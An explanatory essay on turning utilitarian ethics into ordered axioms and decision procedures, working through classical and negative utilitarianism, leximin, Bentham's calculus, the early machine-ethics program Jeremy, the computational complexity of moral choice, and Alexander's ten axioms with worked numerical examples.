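# Utilitarian ethics as ordered axioms and a decision procedure, and what it costs to compute

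## What it means to turn a moral theory into a procedure

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on how it affects everyone's welfare. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick wrote its classic statements between 1789 and 1907. Because the theory deals with amounts of happiness and suffering, it lends itself to arithmetic, and some writers have tried to turn it into a full procedure in which a person or a machine takes in the available acts with their predicted effects and returns the moral one. Christopher Alexander made the fullest attempt to do this with ordered axioms in *Axioms of Morality and Ethics in Negative Utilitarianism* (2014), when he was a mathematics undergraduate at the University of Warwick.

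### One decision under three rules

Suppose a town council can build one of three roads, each of which would affect the same three residents and nobody else. The roads are the options, and the set of options is the menu. For each option, the council predicts how well the rest of each resident's life will go and writes the prediction as one number, which is positive for happiness, negative for suffering and zero for neutral. That number is the resident's welfare, and the row of three numbers is the option's outcome.

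| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Total suffering | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road A | 9 | 8 | −5 | 12 | 5 | −5 |
| Road B | 4 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Road C | 5 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 4 | −2 |

Classical utilitarianism selects the option with the greatest sum, which is road A. Cleo's 5 units of suffering count in full, but the other two residents' 17 units of happiness outweigh them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks the classic view into eleven separate claims, including that only the total matters and that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a theorist can drop one and keep the rest, which is how many of the rival theories arose.

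Negative utilitarianism selects road B. Its strict version counts only the reduction of suffering, while its ordered version puts that first and uses happiness to decide between options that contain equal suffering. *Negative Utilitarianism and Justice* (Contestabile, 2005) starts from Karl Popper's remark that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", which expresses the intuition behind the theory. The best-known objection adds a row for an option that painlessly ends all three lives, so that the outcome reads 0, 0, 0. Because this option contains no suffering, the theory ranks it above every road. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) calls this the traditional rebuttal and replaces the theory's account of value to escape it.

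Leximin compares the worst-off person under each option, then the second worst-off, and so on until there is a difference. Road C wins because its worst-off residents are at −2, while the worst-off under the other two roads are at −3 and −5. An outcome of −2, 0, 0 would beat road C, despite its lower sum, because the worst-off are tied and the second worst-off person does better. Leximin would also rank the row of zeros above all three roads, since every road leaves somebody below zero. But a fourth road that left everyone at 1 would beat the zeros under leximin and under the ordered version of negative utilitarianism, while the strict version would rank the two equally.

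Leximin and ordered negative utilitarianism both rely on lexical priority, an ordering of standards in which a lower one counts only when all higher ones are tied. The name comes from the dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only among words that share the first. Suppose the council minimises suffering first and maximises the sum second. With the figures in the table, the first standard alone selects road B, so the second is not needed. If Cleo's figure under road A were −3, the two roads would tie on suffering and road A would win on the sum, 14 to 3. At −3.01, road B would win again, and no amount of extra happiness for Ana and Ben could change that.

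A lexical ordering can put something other than suffering first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sidgwick used the distribution of goods to break ties between other values, so fairness came last. One could also rank violations of rights ahead of every other harm, in which case no amount of happiness could justify violating a right.

### Criterion and procedure

The three rules, as stated so far, are criteria of rightness: statements of what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can apply them. Road A can satisfy the classical criterion even if the council has no idea what Cleo's figure is. A decision procedure is a sequence of steps that an agent can follow to reach a choice, and it can use only what the agent has. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who point to the practical difficulty of applying the theory fail to keep these two things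 apart. (Philosophers still dispute how far that answer works.)

A criterion can also differ from the best procedure for meeting it in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of investing, where the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best procedure may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people should run the utilitarian calculation before each act. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* observes that the simplest form of the theory nevertheless uses the same formula as both criterion and procedure. What makes an act right is that it has the best consequences, and the way to find the right act is to work out the consequences and compare them. Anyone who turns the theory into an algorithm is deliberately using the formula as a procedure.

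In the encyclopedia's example, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If actual consequences determine what is right, Alice acted wrongly, though perhaps blamelessly. No procedure could have helped her avoid this, because she could not have foreseen the crash. A decision procedure therefore has to use predicted outcomes. Some utilitarians change the criterion of rightness to match, judging acts by their expected consequences, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

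### Two kinds of axiom

In mathematics and economics, an axiom is a premise used to prove something. Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, mentions a standard example from economics, in which two axioms about people's preferences imply that each person has a determinate best choice. A moral theorist can likewise look for premises that imply a particular ranking of outcomes.

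Many people would grant two premises. The first is that an option is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The second is that it makes no difference which person receives which number. These premises do not rank any of the three roads above another. Sorted from worst to best, the outcomes are −5, 8, 9 for road A, −3, 2, 4 for road B and −2, −2, 5 for road C, and in every pair each road is ahead at some position and behind at another. Classical utilitarianism and leximin both satisfy the two premises but disagree about which road to choose. A proof in favour of either theory needs a further premise, and the argument then moves to whether that premise is true.

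An axiom in Alexander's sense is a rule for choosing among options. He takes an intuition about a pair of diagrams, such as that less suffering is better, and turns it into an instruction. The intuitions conflict in the table, where "increase happiness" favours road A and "reduce suffering" favours road B. If the axioms were premises, this contradiction would let any conclusion follow. Because they are rules, Alexander can resolve the conflict by giving each one a priority of application, which he says turns the system into a form of algorithm. The system then lacks the support that a proof would give, because the order is itself an intuition and someone who reverses it makes no logical mistake.

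His own comparison with mathematics blurs this. The equation −1 × −1 = 1 follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic, but he offers it as an example of an axiom, which he describes as something mathematicians define and cannot prove. Since 1 + −1 is zero, −1 × (1 + −1) is also zero. Expanding that product gives −1 + (−1 × −1) = 0, so −1 × −1 must be 1.

Applied axioms either filter or adjust. A filtering axiom removes options and passes the rest to the next axiom. An adjusting axiom changes the numbers in the outcomes before any comparison. Suppose that Cleo alone makes the council's decision, and that an adjusting axiom removes the decision maker's own welfare from every outcome. The remaining welfare numbers are 9 and 8 for road A, 4 and 2 for road B, and 5 and −2 for road C. A filter that minimises suffering now removes only road C, and a filter that maximises the sum then selects road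 A. Without the adjustment, the same two filters select road B. Six of the ten axioms in Alexander's system adjust and four filter, so the system settles much of the moral argument before it applies any filter.

### What the numbers assume

All of this presupposes that welfare can be measured, since otherwise nobody could fill in the table. Alexander assumes that all of a being's emotions and sensations combine, at each moment, into one state between −1 and 1, and that adding these states up over time gives the being's total. He leaves aside how to measure the state physically, apart from an appendix that offers the concentration of certain hormones as a hypothetical example. A thesis on the subject, *The Quantification of 'Happiness'*, denies that pleasure and pain can be measured on a single metrical scale. If that is right, the sum for road A is meaningless because it subtracts 5 of one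 quantity from 17 of another, though the column for total suffering still has meaning.

Even on a single scale, a theory that gives priority to suffering needs an exact zero point to mark where suffering begins, while some other rules give the same answer wherever zero is placed. Suppose the council has set the neutral point too high, so that every entry should be 2 units greater. Each sum rises by 6, so road A still has the largest, and leximin still selects road C. But total suffering becomes 3 for road A, 1 for road B and 0 for road C, so negative utilitarianism switches from B to C.

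Comparison between people is harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what Jones would choose shows what she prefers, but not whether her preference is stronger than Smith's. Utilitarians have proposed many solutions, and each has drawn criticism. If one unit on Cleo's scale were worth three on the others', total suffering would be 15, 9 and 8, and negative utilitarianism would again switch to road C. Leximin needs less information than the other two rules because it uses only who is worse off than whom, not by how much.

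The procedure also depends on prediction. Ideally, Alexander writes, the decision maker would foresee how each option affects every conscious being in existence, but he grants that this is impossible and recommends looking at a small, local group. Bad forecasts harm any rule, but under lexical priority even small errors can have large effects. If forecasts are accurate only to the nearest unit or two, the decision maker cannot distinguish road B's 3 units of suffering from road C's 4. The filter still removes road C, and no later axiom can restore it.

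### Counting the steps

Even if the table is complete and correct, choosing from it takes work. Complexity theory measures this work by the number of elementary steps as a function of the size of the input. It counts steps rather than seconds because a faster computer performs the same steps in less time, as Stenseke (2024) explains in *On the computational complexity of ethics*. Finding the greatest sum among *m* options for *n* people takes roughly *m* × *n* steps, which is fewer than ten for the roads and about a million for a thousand options and a thousand residents. Doubling the size of the table doubles the work, and this linear growth is easy for a computer to handle.

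Comparing every option becomes difficult when the options are combinations. Stenseke uses the example of a salad bar where ingredients that taste good separately may taste awful together, so the only way to be sure of finding the best salad is to try every mixture. Three ingredients allow 7 salads, four allow 15, and *n* allow 2ⁿ − 1. The number grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each new ingredient. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take 34 years to taste at one per second. At a billion per second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for the last figure, which is the time at one salad per second.) Similarly, a council with 30 separate yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion possible plans, even though the list of decisions fits on a single page.

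A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as *n*² or *n*³. For an input of size 60, *n*³ is 216,000, while 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the classes of yes-or-no questions that matter here, including P, the class of tractable ones.

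NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" has a proof that one can check quickly. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take very long to assemble but can be checked at a glance. "Is there a plan with total welfare of at least 100?" is also in NP, provided that the total for any given plan is easy to compute, because a plan that reaches 100 is itself the proof. A problem is NP-hard if one can quickly translate every NP problem into it, which makes it at least as hard as all of them. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

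A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. One example is whether a given plan is the best available. A single better plan shows that the answer is "no", while confirming a "yes" seems to require searching through all the other plans. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. The textbook example is whether a logical formula is true under all 2ⁿ ways of assigning "true" or "false" to its *n* variables.

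PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (again a fixed power of the input size), however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Solving one is typically like working out whether a player can force a win in a game, which requires a move that leaves the player with a good next move for every possible reply, and so on until the win. Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in 1980 that a version of Go on a board of arbitrary size is PSPACE-complete.

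These labels describe the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each size. An NP-hard problem can have many easy instances, so a council cannot work out from the label alone how long its own decision will take. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, the worst case is often a more reliable guide to difficulty than the average, unless one can make fairly specific assumptions about which inputs will occur.

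Mathematicians have proved that some problems solvable in exponential time lie outside P, but they have not proved that P differs from NP, NP from co-NP, or even P from PSPACE. Most researchers believe that P and NP are distinct, but Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, still described the question in late November 2026 as unproved since 1971. A few days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, wrote of rumoured discoveries, but not of a proof that anyone can check. If P equals PSPACE, the PSPACE-complete problems would be tractable, as would everything in NP and co-NP.

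## The calculi of Hutcheson and Bentham, and a program built on Bentham's

The wish to put morality into formulas is older than Bentham. Francis Hutcheson, a Scottish moral philosopher, wanted "a universal Canon to compute the Morality of any Actions" and offered one in 1725. Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, bases it on six "Propositions, or Axioms". M is the "moment of good", the quantity of public good that an agent produces. B is the agent's benevolence, A the agent's ability, S self-love and I the private interest that self-love secures. In the Liberty Fund edition of the text, the formulas come to this:

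| Axiom | Formula | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M = B × A | always |
| 2 | I = S × A | always |
| 3 | M = B × 1 | two agents have equal ability |
| 4 | M = A × 1 | two agents have equal benevolence |
| 5 | B = M / A | always |
| 6 | B = (M − I) / A | the agent also gains from the act |
| 6 | B = (M + I) / A | the act costs the agent something |

Axioms 3, 4 and 5 are only axiom 1 rearranged. Axiom 6 adds self-love as another force, which either supports or opposes benevolence.

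Suppose a merchant with an ability of 10 does 5 units of public good, and a labourer with an ability of 2 does 2 units. The merchant's benevolence is 5/10, or 0.5, and the labourer's is 2/2, or 1, so the labourer is more virtuous even though the merchant did more good. If the merchant also acted for a private gain of 3, his benevolence falls to (5 − 3)/10, or 0.2. If the labourer gave up an advantage of 1, her benevolence rises to (2 + 1)/2, or 1.5. But Hutcheson holds that the ratio M/A can never exceed 1, since nobody can act beyond their natural ability. He gives no units for ability or interest, so it is hard to say whether the labourer's 1.5 is a mistake or extra credit for sacrifice.

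The formulas therefore measure the agent's character and do not select an option. Hutcheson says that axiom 6 covers only the outward marks by which people must judge, since they cannot see into each other's hearts. An advantage the agent did not intend does not change the virtue of the act. Unlike Alexander's axioms, these have no order of priority.

Hutcheson has a separate rule for choosing between actions. If two actions bring equal happiness, the better one reaches more people, and if they reach equal numbers, the better one brings more happiness. The best action procures "the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". He wants the agent to include harm that other people's folly will probably cause, and to compute the probabilities on both sides. But he allows the "Dignity, or moral Importance of Persons" to make up for small numbers, which classical utilitarianism does not.

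His rule multiplies the quantity of good by the number of people who enjoy it. This works if everyone receives the same amount. Ana, Ben and Cleo received different amounts from each road, so someone has to work out each person's share and then add the shares together.

### Bentham's seven circumstances

Bentham gives instructions for doing so in chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He writes for a legislator, whose instruments are pleasures and pains and who therefore needs to know their value. Seven circumstances determine it:

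1. intensity
2. duration
3. certainty or uncertainty
4. propinquity or remoteness, meaning how soon the feeling will come
5. fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow
6. purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow
7. extent, the number of people affected

Bentham notes that fecundity and purity are strictly properties of the act, not of the feeling. His procedure starts with one person and values (1) each pleasure the act produces at first, (2) each pain it produces at first, (3) each later pleasure, and (4) each later pain. Steps 3 and 4 already account for fecundity and purity, so anyone who also multiplied the first pleasure by a score for fecundity would count the same thing twice. Step 5 is to sum the pleasures and the pains and take the balance, which is the act's tendency for that person. Step 6 is to repeat this for everyone affected,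 add up the good balances and the bad ones, and take the balance of the two totals.

Suppose the council wants to celebrate its new road with ten residents and can afford either fireworks or a supper. Both events would be on the same evening, so the example leaves out remoteness. The fireworks might affect one resident, Dora, as follows, with intensity on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Dora's feeling | Intensity | Hours | Chance | Value |
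|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the display | 8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | +3.0 |
| Standing in the cold | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2.0 |
| Talking about it the next day | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Tiredness at work | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | −1.0 |

Her balance is +1.5. Seven other residents feel as she does. The remaining two dread loud noises, and each has a 0.75 chance of suffering at an intensity of 4 for an hour and a half, which comes to −4.5. The total for the fireworks is therefore 8 × 1.5 − 2 × 4.5, or +3. At the supper, everyone would enjoy the company at an intensity of 3 for an hour and then dislike the clearing up at an intensity of 1 for two and a half hours. Both are certain and have no later effects, so the balance is +0.5 for each of the ten residents and +5 in total.

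Both events therefore have what Bentham calls a good tendency. His six steps, which judge one act at a time, end there. To choose between the events, the council has to compare their balances, a step Bentham does not list. The supper has the higher balance, 5 to 3.

A council that did the whole exercise would need to record at least four feelings for each resident and event, even where some are zero. Each feeling needs four figures, for intensity, duration, certainty and remoteness. That makes 16 figures per resident for each event, 160 per event and 320 for both events. If the council multiplies the four figures for each feeling, the calculation takes 240 multiplications, 78 additions and one comparison. A clerk could do the arithmetic in an afternoon, but the council would still need a source for the 320 estimates, and it would need more estimates for residents with several distinct pleasures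 at once.

### What Bentham leaves open

The example multiplied intensity, duration and chance, but Bentham's chapter contains no such rule. He says only that a pleasure is worth more or less "according to" these circumstances. Duration is measured in hours and chance as a number between 0 and 1, but intensity has no unit. If Dora and the seven who feel as she does rate the display at 9 instead of 8, the ranking of feelings by intensity stays the same. But each of their balances rises to 1.875, the fireworks now total +6, and the council should cancel the supper. People who can say which of two feelings is stronger, but not by how much, therefore cannot provide the intensities that the calculation needs.

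Multiplication also treats half an hour at intensity 8 as equal to four hours at intensity 1. Someone who thinks intense feelings should count more than proportionally might square the intensity first, which the chapter doesn't rule out. With the original ratings, the fireworks would then have a balance of 152 and the supper 65.

Remoteness is no better defined. Warke reports that Bentham, in his *Codification Proposal* of 1822, multiplied duration by probability and then discounted the result at the prevailing rate of interest on money. At 5 per cent, a pleasure two years away is worth about 95 per cent as much as the same pleasure one year away. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2008) stipulates, "for the sake of argument", that one divides the expected value by the remoteness, which makes the pleasure two years away worth only half as much as the one a year away. One can also object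 to any discount. A headache next year will hurt as much as a headache tomorrow, and if distance matters only because distant events are less certain, Bentham's separate factor for certainty already accounts for it.

Bentham defends the method by comparing it to how people value land. Everyone agrees, he says, that an estate is worth more the longer the owner will hold it, the more certain he is to get it and the sooner he will have it. But he adds that a buyer never considers the intensity, fecundity or purity of the pleasures, because these depend on what each owner will do with the land. So the comparison supports only the circumstances that can be measured as time or probability. It gives no evidence that anyone has ever put a figure on intensity, which the choice between the fireworks and the supper depended on.

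### Several dimensions and no best choice

By 1822 Bentham had conceded that intensity is "not susceptible of precise expression", although he thought the other circumstances were. Warke builds an argument on this concession. On his reading, happiness is a vector, a list of separate quantities for the different kinds of pleasure and pain. An act produces a dose of each kind, measured in units of time after discounts for uncertainty and remoteness. Each person has an intensity weight for each kind, and both the doses and the weights are needed to calculate the act's value.

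In his example, two friends, Ben and Geri, choose between an exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs, some of which religious authorities have condemned, and a smaller exhibition of Ansel Adams's.

| | Pleasure of the eye | Pleasure of friendship | Pain of impiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapplethorpe | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Adams | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben's weights | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Geri's weights | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

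For Ben, the Mapplethorpe exhibition is worth 3.6 + 7.2 − 4, or 6.8, and the Adams exhibition is worth 9. Geri does not mind impiety, so for her the Mapplethorpe exhibition is worth 7.2 and the Adams exhibition 6. The doses are the same for both of them, but Ben prefers the Adams exhibition and Geri prefers the Mapplethorpe.

This assumes that Ben knows his weights exactly. He might only be able to place his aversion to impiety somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.1, the Mapplethorpe exhibition is worth 10 to him and beats the Adams exhibition, which is worth 9. At 0.5, it is worth only 6.8 and loses. The ranking changes at 0.225. If the weight has no exact value, as Warke believes, then more careful measurement will not help, and neither exhibition is Ben's best choice. He is not indifferent between them either. If he were, he would prefer a slightly better Adams exhibition to the Mapplethorpe.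 But raising the Adams exhibition's visual dose from 6 to 7 increases its value only to 9.3, which is still between 6.8 and 10, so neither exhibition is best.

Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming completeness, which means that a person faced with any two outcomes prefers one, prefers the other or is exactly indifferent. Warke rejects the assumption and describes people who dither. If he is right, no procedure can be guaranteed to return a single best option, however good its forecasts are. But some comparisons don't depend on the exact weights. An exhibition with doses of 12, 6 and 0 would be at least as good as both of the others for anyone who likes beauty and friendship and does not enjoy impiety. A procedure could safely eliminate options on that basis and then stop, perhaps with several left.

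Warke also attributes to Bentham and Mill the stronger view that the kinds of pleasure are irreducibly separate, with no common measure. This is harder to reconcile with Bentham's text. In step 5 he tells the reader to "sum up all the values of all the pleasures", and values without a common measure can't be summed. Bentham's 1822 concession shows that he thought intensity imprecise, which is enough to support the case of Ben's dithering but not the stronger view.

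The result for both friends together also depends on how their weights are scaled. Bentham wanted everybody to count for one and nobody for more than one. Warke applies this by scaling each person's weights to add up to 1, as Ben's and Geri's do. The totals are then 15 for the Adams exhibition and 14 for the Mapplethorpe, so the friends should see the Adams. But Ben's weights add up to 1 only because his aversion counts as a negative number, which allows his positive weights to be larger. One could just as well ignore the signs and require the sizes of the weights to add up to 1. Ben's weights then halve, Geri's stay the same, and the Mapplethorpe exhibition wins by 10.6 to 10.5. Both methods treat the two friends alike, and Bentham's maxim does not determine which to use.

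The choice of method matters more in a large population. Warke imagines a city council that can sponsor only one of the exhibitions, in a city where everyone is like Ben or like Geri. A Ben loses 2.2 units from the wrong exhibition and a Geri loses 1.2, so the council should sponsor the Adams if Bens make up more than about 35 per cent of the population. If the council ignores the signs, a Ben loses only 1.1 and the threshold rises to about 52 per cent. When the share of Bens is between those two figures, the right decision depends on which scaling convention the council uses.

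### What Bentham expected of the procedure

In the same chapter, Bentham says that nobody should expect the calculation to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment", or before every decision of a legislature or a court. He adds that people may always keep the process in view, and that the closer their actual reasoning comes to it, the closer that reasoning will be to exact. Warke, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, reads the greatest happiness principle as a criterion and not a procedure.

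But carrying out more of the steps can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a clerk uses the original figures for the fireworks and carries out every step except the fourth, so that he leaves out the later pains. Each of the eight residents who enjoy the display gains a point, so the fireworks rise from +3 to +11. The supper, which has no later pains, stays at +5, and the clerk wrongly picks the fireworks. Had he stopped after the second step, he would have valued the fireworks at 8 × 1 − 9, or −1, and correctly picked the supper.

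### Jeremy, a program from 2005

Some of these difficulties became design decisions when researchers wrote software to do the sums. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, a team of computer scientists and a philosopher, named their program Jeremy, after Bentham. They presented their early work in *Towards Machine Ethics*, a paper at the autumn 2005 symposium on machine ethics held by AAAI, an association of AI researchers (AAAI, 2005). They give a fuller account in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), where they explain that they began with hedonistic act utilitarianism because it was the one theory that clearly tried to make ethics computable. The program is tiny by today's standards and is of historical interest.

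The general formula adds up intensity × duration × probability over everyone affected, according to CogSci Summaries, a site that condenses research articles and takes the formula from a paper that the Andersons published in 2007. Jeremy itself asks for less. The user types in a description of an action and the name of a person it affects, and then picks one of five levels of pleasure and one of three levels of likelihood:

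| Pleasure | Score | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very pleasurable | 2 | Very likely | 0.8 |
| Somewhat pleasurable | 1 | Somewhat likely | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | Not very likely | 0.2 |
| Somewhat displeasurable | −1 | | |
| Very displeasurable | −2 | | |

The user repeats this for each person and each action. Jeremy multiplies the two scores, adds the products for each action and displays the action or actions with the highest total.

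For two events and ten residents, the user makes 40 estimates instead of 320. Most of the reduction comes from omissions. Jeremy has no entry for remoteness, and fecundity and purity count only if the user considers later effects when choosing a level. The program also merges intensity and duration into a single "amount" of pleasure. Bentham did not explain how to combine a strong, short pleasure with a weak, long one, and Jeremy leaves the user to do this by feel before it calculates anything.

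The levels are also coarse. After the program multiplies the scores, each person can contribute only 13 different values, from −1.6 to 1.6. Suppose one action would very probably cause one person agony, and another would very probably cause three people mild annoyance. The agony scores −2 × 0.8, or −1.6, because no lower level exists. The annoyance scores −0.8 per person, or −2.4 in total, so Jeremy recommends the action that causes agony. Bentham's own method has no such limit, since a person using it can enter as large a figure for the agony as seems right. A longer scale would fix this case, but someone would then have to decide how many mild annoyances equal one agony, which requires the missing unit of intensity.

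Anderson and colleagues claimed that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person, and perhaps better, "given the same data". An ideal version would calculate strictly where people only estimate, be impartial and consider every possible action. The claim is right about the arithmetic, but the user of Jeremy has to name the actions, list the people and forecast how each of them will feel, so the user's bias or forgetfulness can affect the result. Jeremy also does not generate options, which a program would have to do to consider every possible action.

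The team soon moved on for a different reason. They thought the theory was consistent, complete and capable of being made practical, but that it failed their fourth test, agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override any of them. Ross left people to judge by intuition which duty is stronger in a given case. The team's next program, MedEthEx, learned how to decide this from ethicists' judgments about patients who refuse treatment. Training on four of the 18 possible cases was enough to produce a principle that covered the other 14. MedEthEx still scored how far an act satisfied or violated each duty on a scale from −2 to 2.

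## Alexander's ten axioms: the six that rewrite the outcomes

Alexander kept utilitarianism and added rules until its verdicts suited his intuitions better, whereas Jeremy's makers gave the theory up because some of its verdicts clashed with intuition. His paper appeared in *Reinvention*, an international journal of undergraduate research, as he entered the third year of his degree. He starts from negative utilitarianism, which he finds more intuitive than the classical theory because the latter permits an attack whenever the attacker's enjoyment exceeds the victim's pain. He then extends it to cover selflessness, past experience, equality, population size and abortion.

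Only welfare and its distribution matter morally in this system. Honesty and rights count only because they usually promote happiness. Alexander adds that rights conflict, since a town breaches a right to privacy if it installs CCTV cameras and a right to security if it doesn't.

### The unit and the list

A being's state at time t is a number h(t) between −1 and 1, where 1 is the best possible state. The being's welfare is the area under the curve, ∫ h(t) dt. A happiness-second is one second in the best possible state, and a happiness-year is one year in it. In Alexander's example, five minutes at 0.4 followed by five minutes at −0.1 is worth 120 − 30 = 90 happiness-seconds, while ten minutes at a steady 0.2 is worth 120. He suggests that a dog, being less sentient, might range only from −0.1 to 0.1, so its best possible decade would be worth one happiness-year.

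An outcome records each being's total from the decision until death, not the change that an option makes, because measuring change would require treating one of the options as the default. Every being that appears under one option must appear under all of them, with a zero wherever it does not exist. The axioms then apply in this order:

| Priority | Axiom | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconsequence | adds each being's happiness and suffering into one total |
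| 2 | Prior Utility | adds what each being has already experienced |
| 3 | Selflessness | removes the decision maker |
| 4 | Communicated Selflessness | raises the total of anyone who volunteers to count for less |
| 5 | Potential Consciousness | multiplies a developing organism's total by its chance of survival |
| 6 | Creation | sets the total of each happy new being to zero |
| 7 | Negative Utilitarianism | keeps the options with the least suffering |
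| 8 | Negative Equality | keeps those that share suffering most equally |
| 9 | Positive Equality | keeps those that share happiness most equally |
| 10 | Utilitarianism | keeps those with the greatest sum |

Alexander says that some of these priorities are not vital and only help with computation. This is true of the adjusting axioms. Once Inconsequence produces the totals, the other five give the same final numbers in almost any order, because they either act on different beings or add fixed amounts. But the order of the four filters can change the verdict.

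### A decision that affects four beings

Mia can stay where she is, move near her friend Ben or move near her friend Ann. If she moves, she will have a child, and the example treats it as the same child in both places. The predicted totals, in happiness-years, are these:

| Option | Mia | Ann | Ben | Child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| Move near Ben | −3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
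| Move near Ann | 0 | 4 | −2 | 3 | 5 |

The figures already reflect Inconsequence, since each is a single total. Ann's life so far totals 1 and Ben's totals −2, so Prior Utility changes Ann's figures to 3, 2 and 5 and Ben's to −3, −1 and −4. Selflessness deletes Mia's column. Ben has offered to waive one happiness-year, so Communicated Selflessness raises his figures to −2, 0 and −3. Nobody is pregnant yet, so Potential Consciousness does not apply. Creation changes the child's 6 and 3 to zeros.

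| Option | Ann | Ben | Child | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Move near Ben | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move near Ann | 5 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

The filter against suffering now selects the move near Ben, and selflessness explains the new verdict, not the priority of suffering. On the original figures, Mia should stay under both classical and negative utilitarianism. Staying has a total of 6, against 5 for each move, and involves only 1 unit of suffering, against 3 near Ben and 2 near Ann. Applying selflessness alone to the original table deletes Mia's −3, which leaves 1 unit of suffering if she stays, 0 near Ben and 2 near Ann. If one applies the other five axioms and keeps Mia in the table, with a past total of zero, the suffering comes to 2, 3 and 3 respectively, and she should stay.

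### One total for each life

Alexander defends Inconsequence with the example of revising for exams. Most people accept some suffering now for more happiness later, and it would be odd for a moral theory to forbid this for the sake of the person who benefits. The axiom therefore lets happiness outweigh suffering within a life, while the filters forbid this between lives. The website Socrethics describes a similar negative utilitarianism, in which one person's happiness cannot compensate for another's suffering, and cites Karl Popper and Derek Parfit among its sources.

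This gives the system an answer to a case by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, which the Center for Reducing Suffering quotes. In one outcome, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person has a century of torture and everyone else has a century of neither pleasure nor pain. A negative utilitarian who adds up every moment of suffering must choose the torture if the population is large enough. That takes about 32 billion people if the pinprick lasts one second at −0.1 and the torture is at −1 throughout. Under Inconsequence, each blissful life totals almost 100, so the filter finds no suffering to count in the first outcome, and the system chooses it.

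But the same addition hides suffering that most people would want a negative utilitarian to notice. Ten years in the worst possible state and thirty in the best add up to 20, as do forty years at a steady 0.5, so the system treats the two lives as equal even though one contains a decade of agony. In the exam example, students also usually agree to revise, but Inconsequence applies just as much when someone else imposes the bad years.

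Prior Utility extends the sum back to birth. Alexander argues that what matters is a being's total at the end of its life. He grants that it may seem counterintuitive to make a happy person suffer so that someone with an unhappy past can have a little happiness. He replies that this can only go on up to a certain point, and that the axiom justifies making happy people less happy to help those who have suffered. *Population axiology*, Greaves's survey of theories that compare populations, reports that virtually all of that literature also uses whole-life totals.

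Ann's past is the same whichever option Mia chooses, so adding it just moves Ann's zero point. This can change the result of a filter against suffering, but not a ranking by sums. If Ann already has fifty happiness-years behind her, she could spend fifty years in the worst possible state before the filter had any effect.

A hospital has one dose of painkiller and two patients. An old woman with a lifetime total of 40 faces a week of severe pain, and a man with a lifetime total of −1 faces an hour's headache. Treating her would raise a total that is already positive, while treating him would slightly reduce his deficit. The filter against suffering comes before anything that rewards happiness, so the man gets the dose, and he would get it even if his headache lasted only a minute. Alexander's axioms were meant to soften negative utilitarianism, but here they leave the greater pain untreated.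 To calculate the totals, the hospital would also need both patients' emotional histories, which no doctor has.

### The decision maker's own welfare

Alexander admits that Selflessness makes the system very difficult to follow completely, since the decision maker may have to suffer significantly for someone else's benefit. He thinks some people will still find the resulting morality warm and socially applicable. The axiom sets no limit on the sacrifice. If moving near Ben had left Mia at −90, the axiom would still have removed her column before the comparison.

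It also makes the verdict depend on who chooses. Suppose Mia asks Ann to decide for her, with the same three outcomes and a past total of zero for Mia. The calculation now leaves out Ann's column and includes Mia's. Total suffering is 2 if Mia stays, 3 if she moves near Ben and 3 if she moves near Ann, so Ann should tell her to stay. If Ben decides, the totals are 0, 3 and 0, which rules out moving near Ben, the option Mia herself ought to choose. A stranger, whose own welfare is not at stake, would have to count everyone in the table and would also choose staying.

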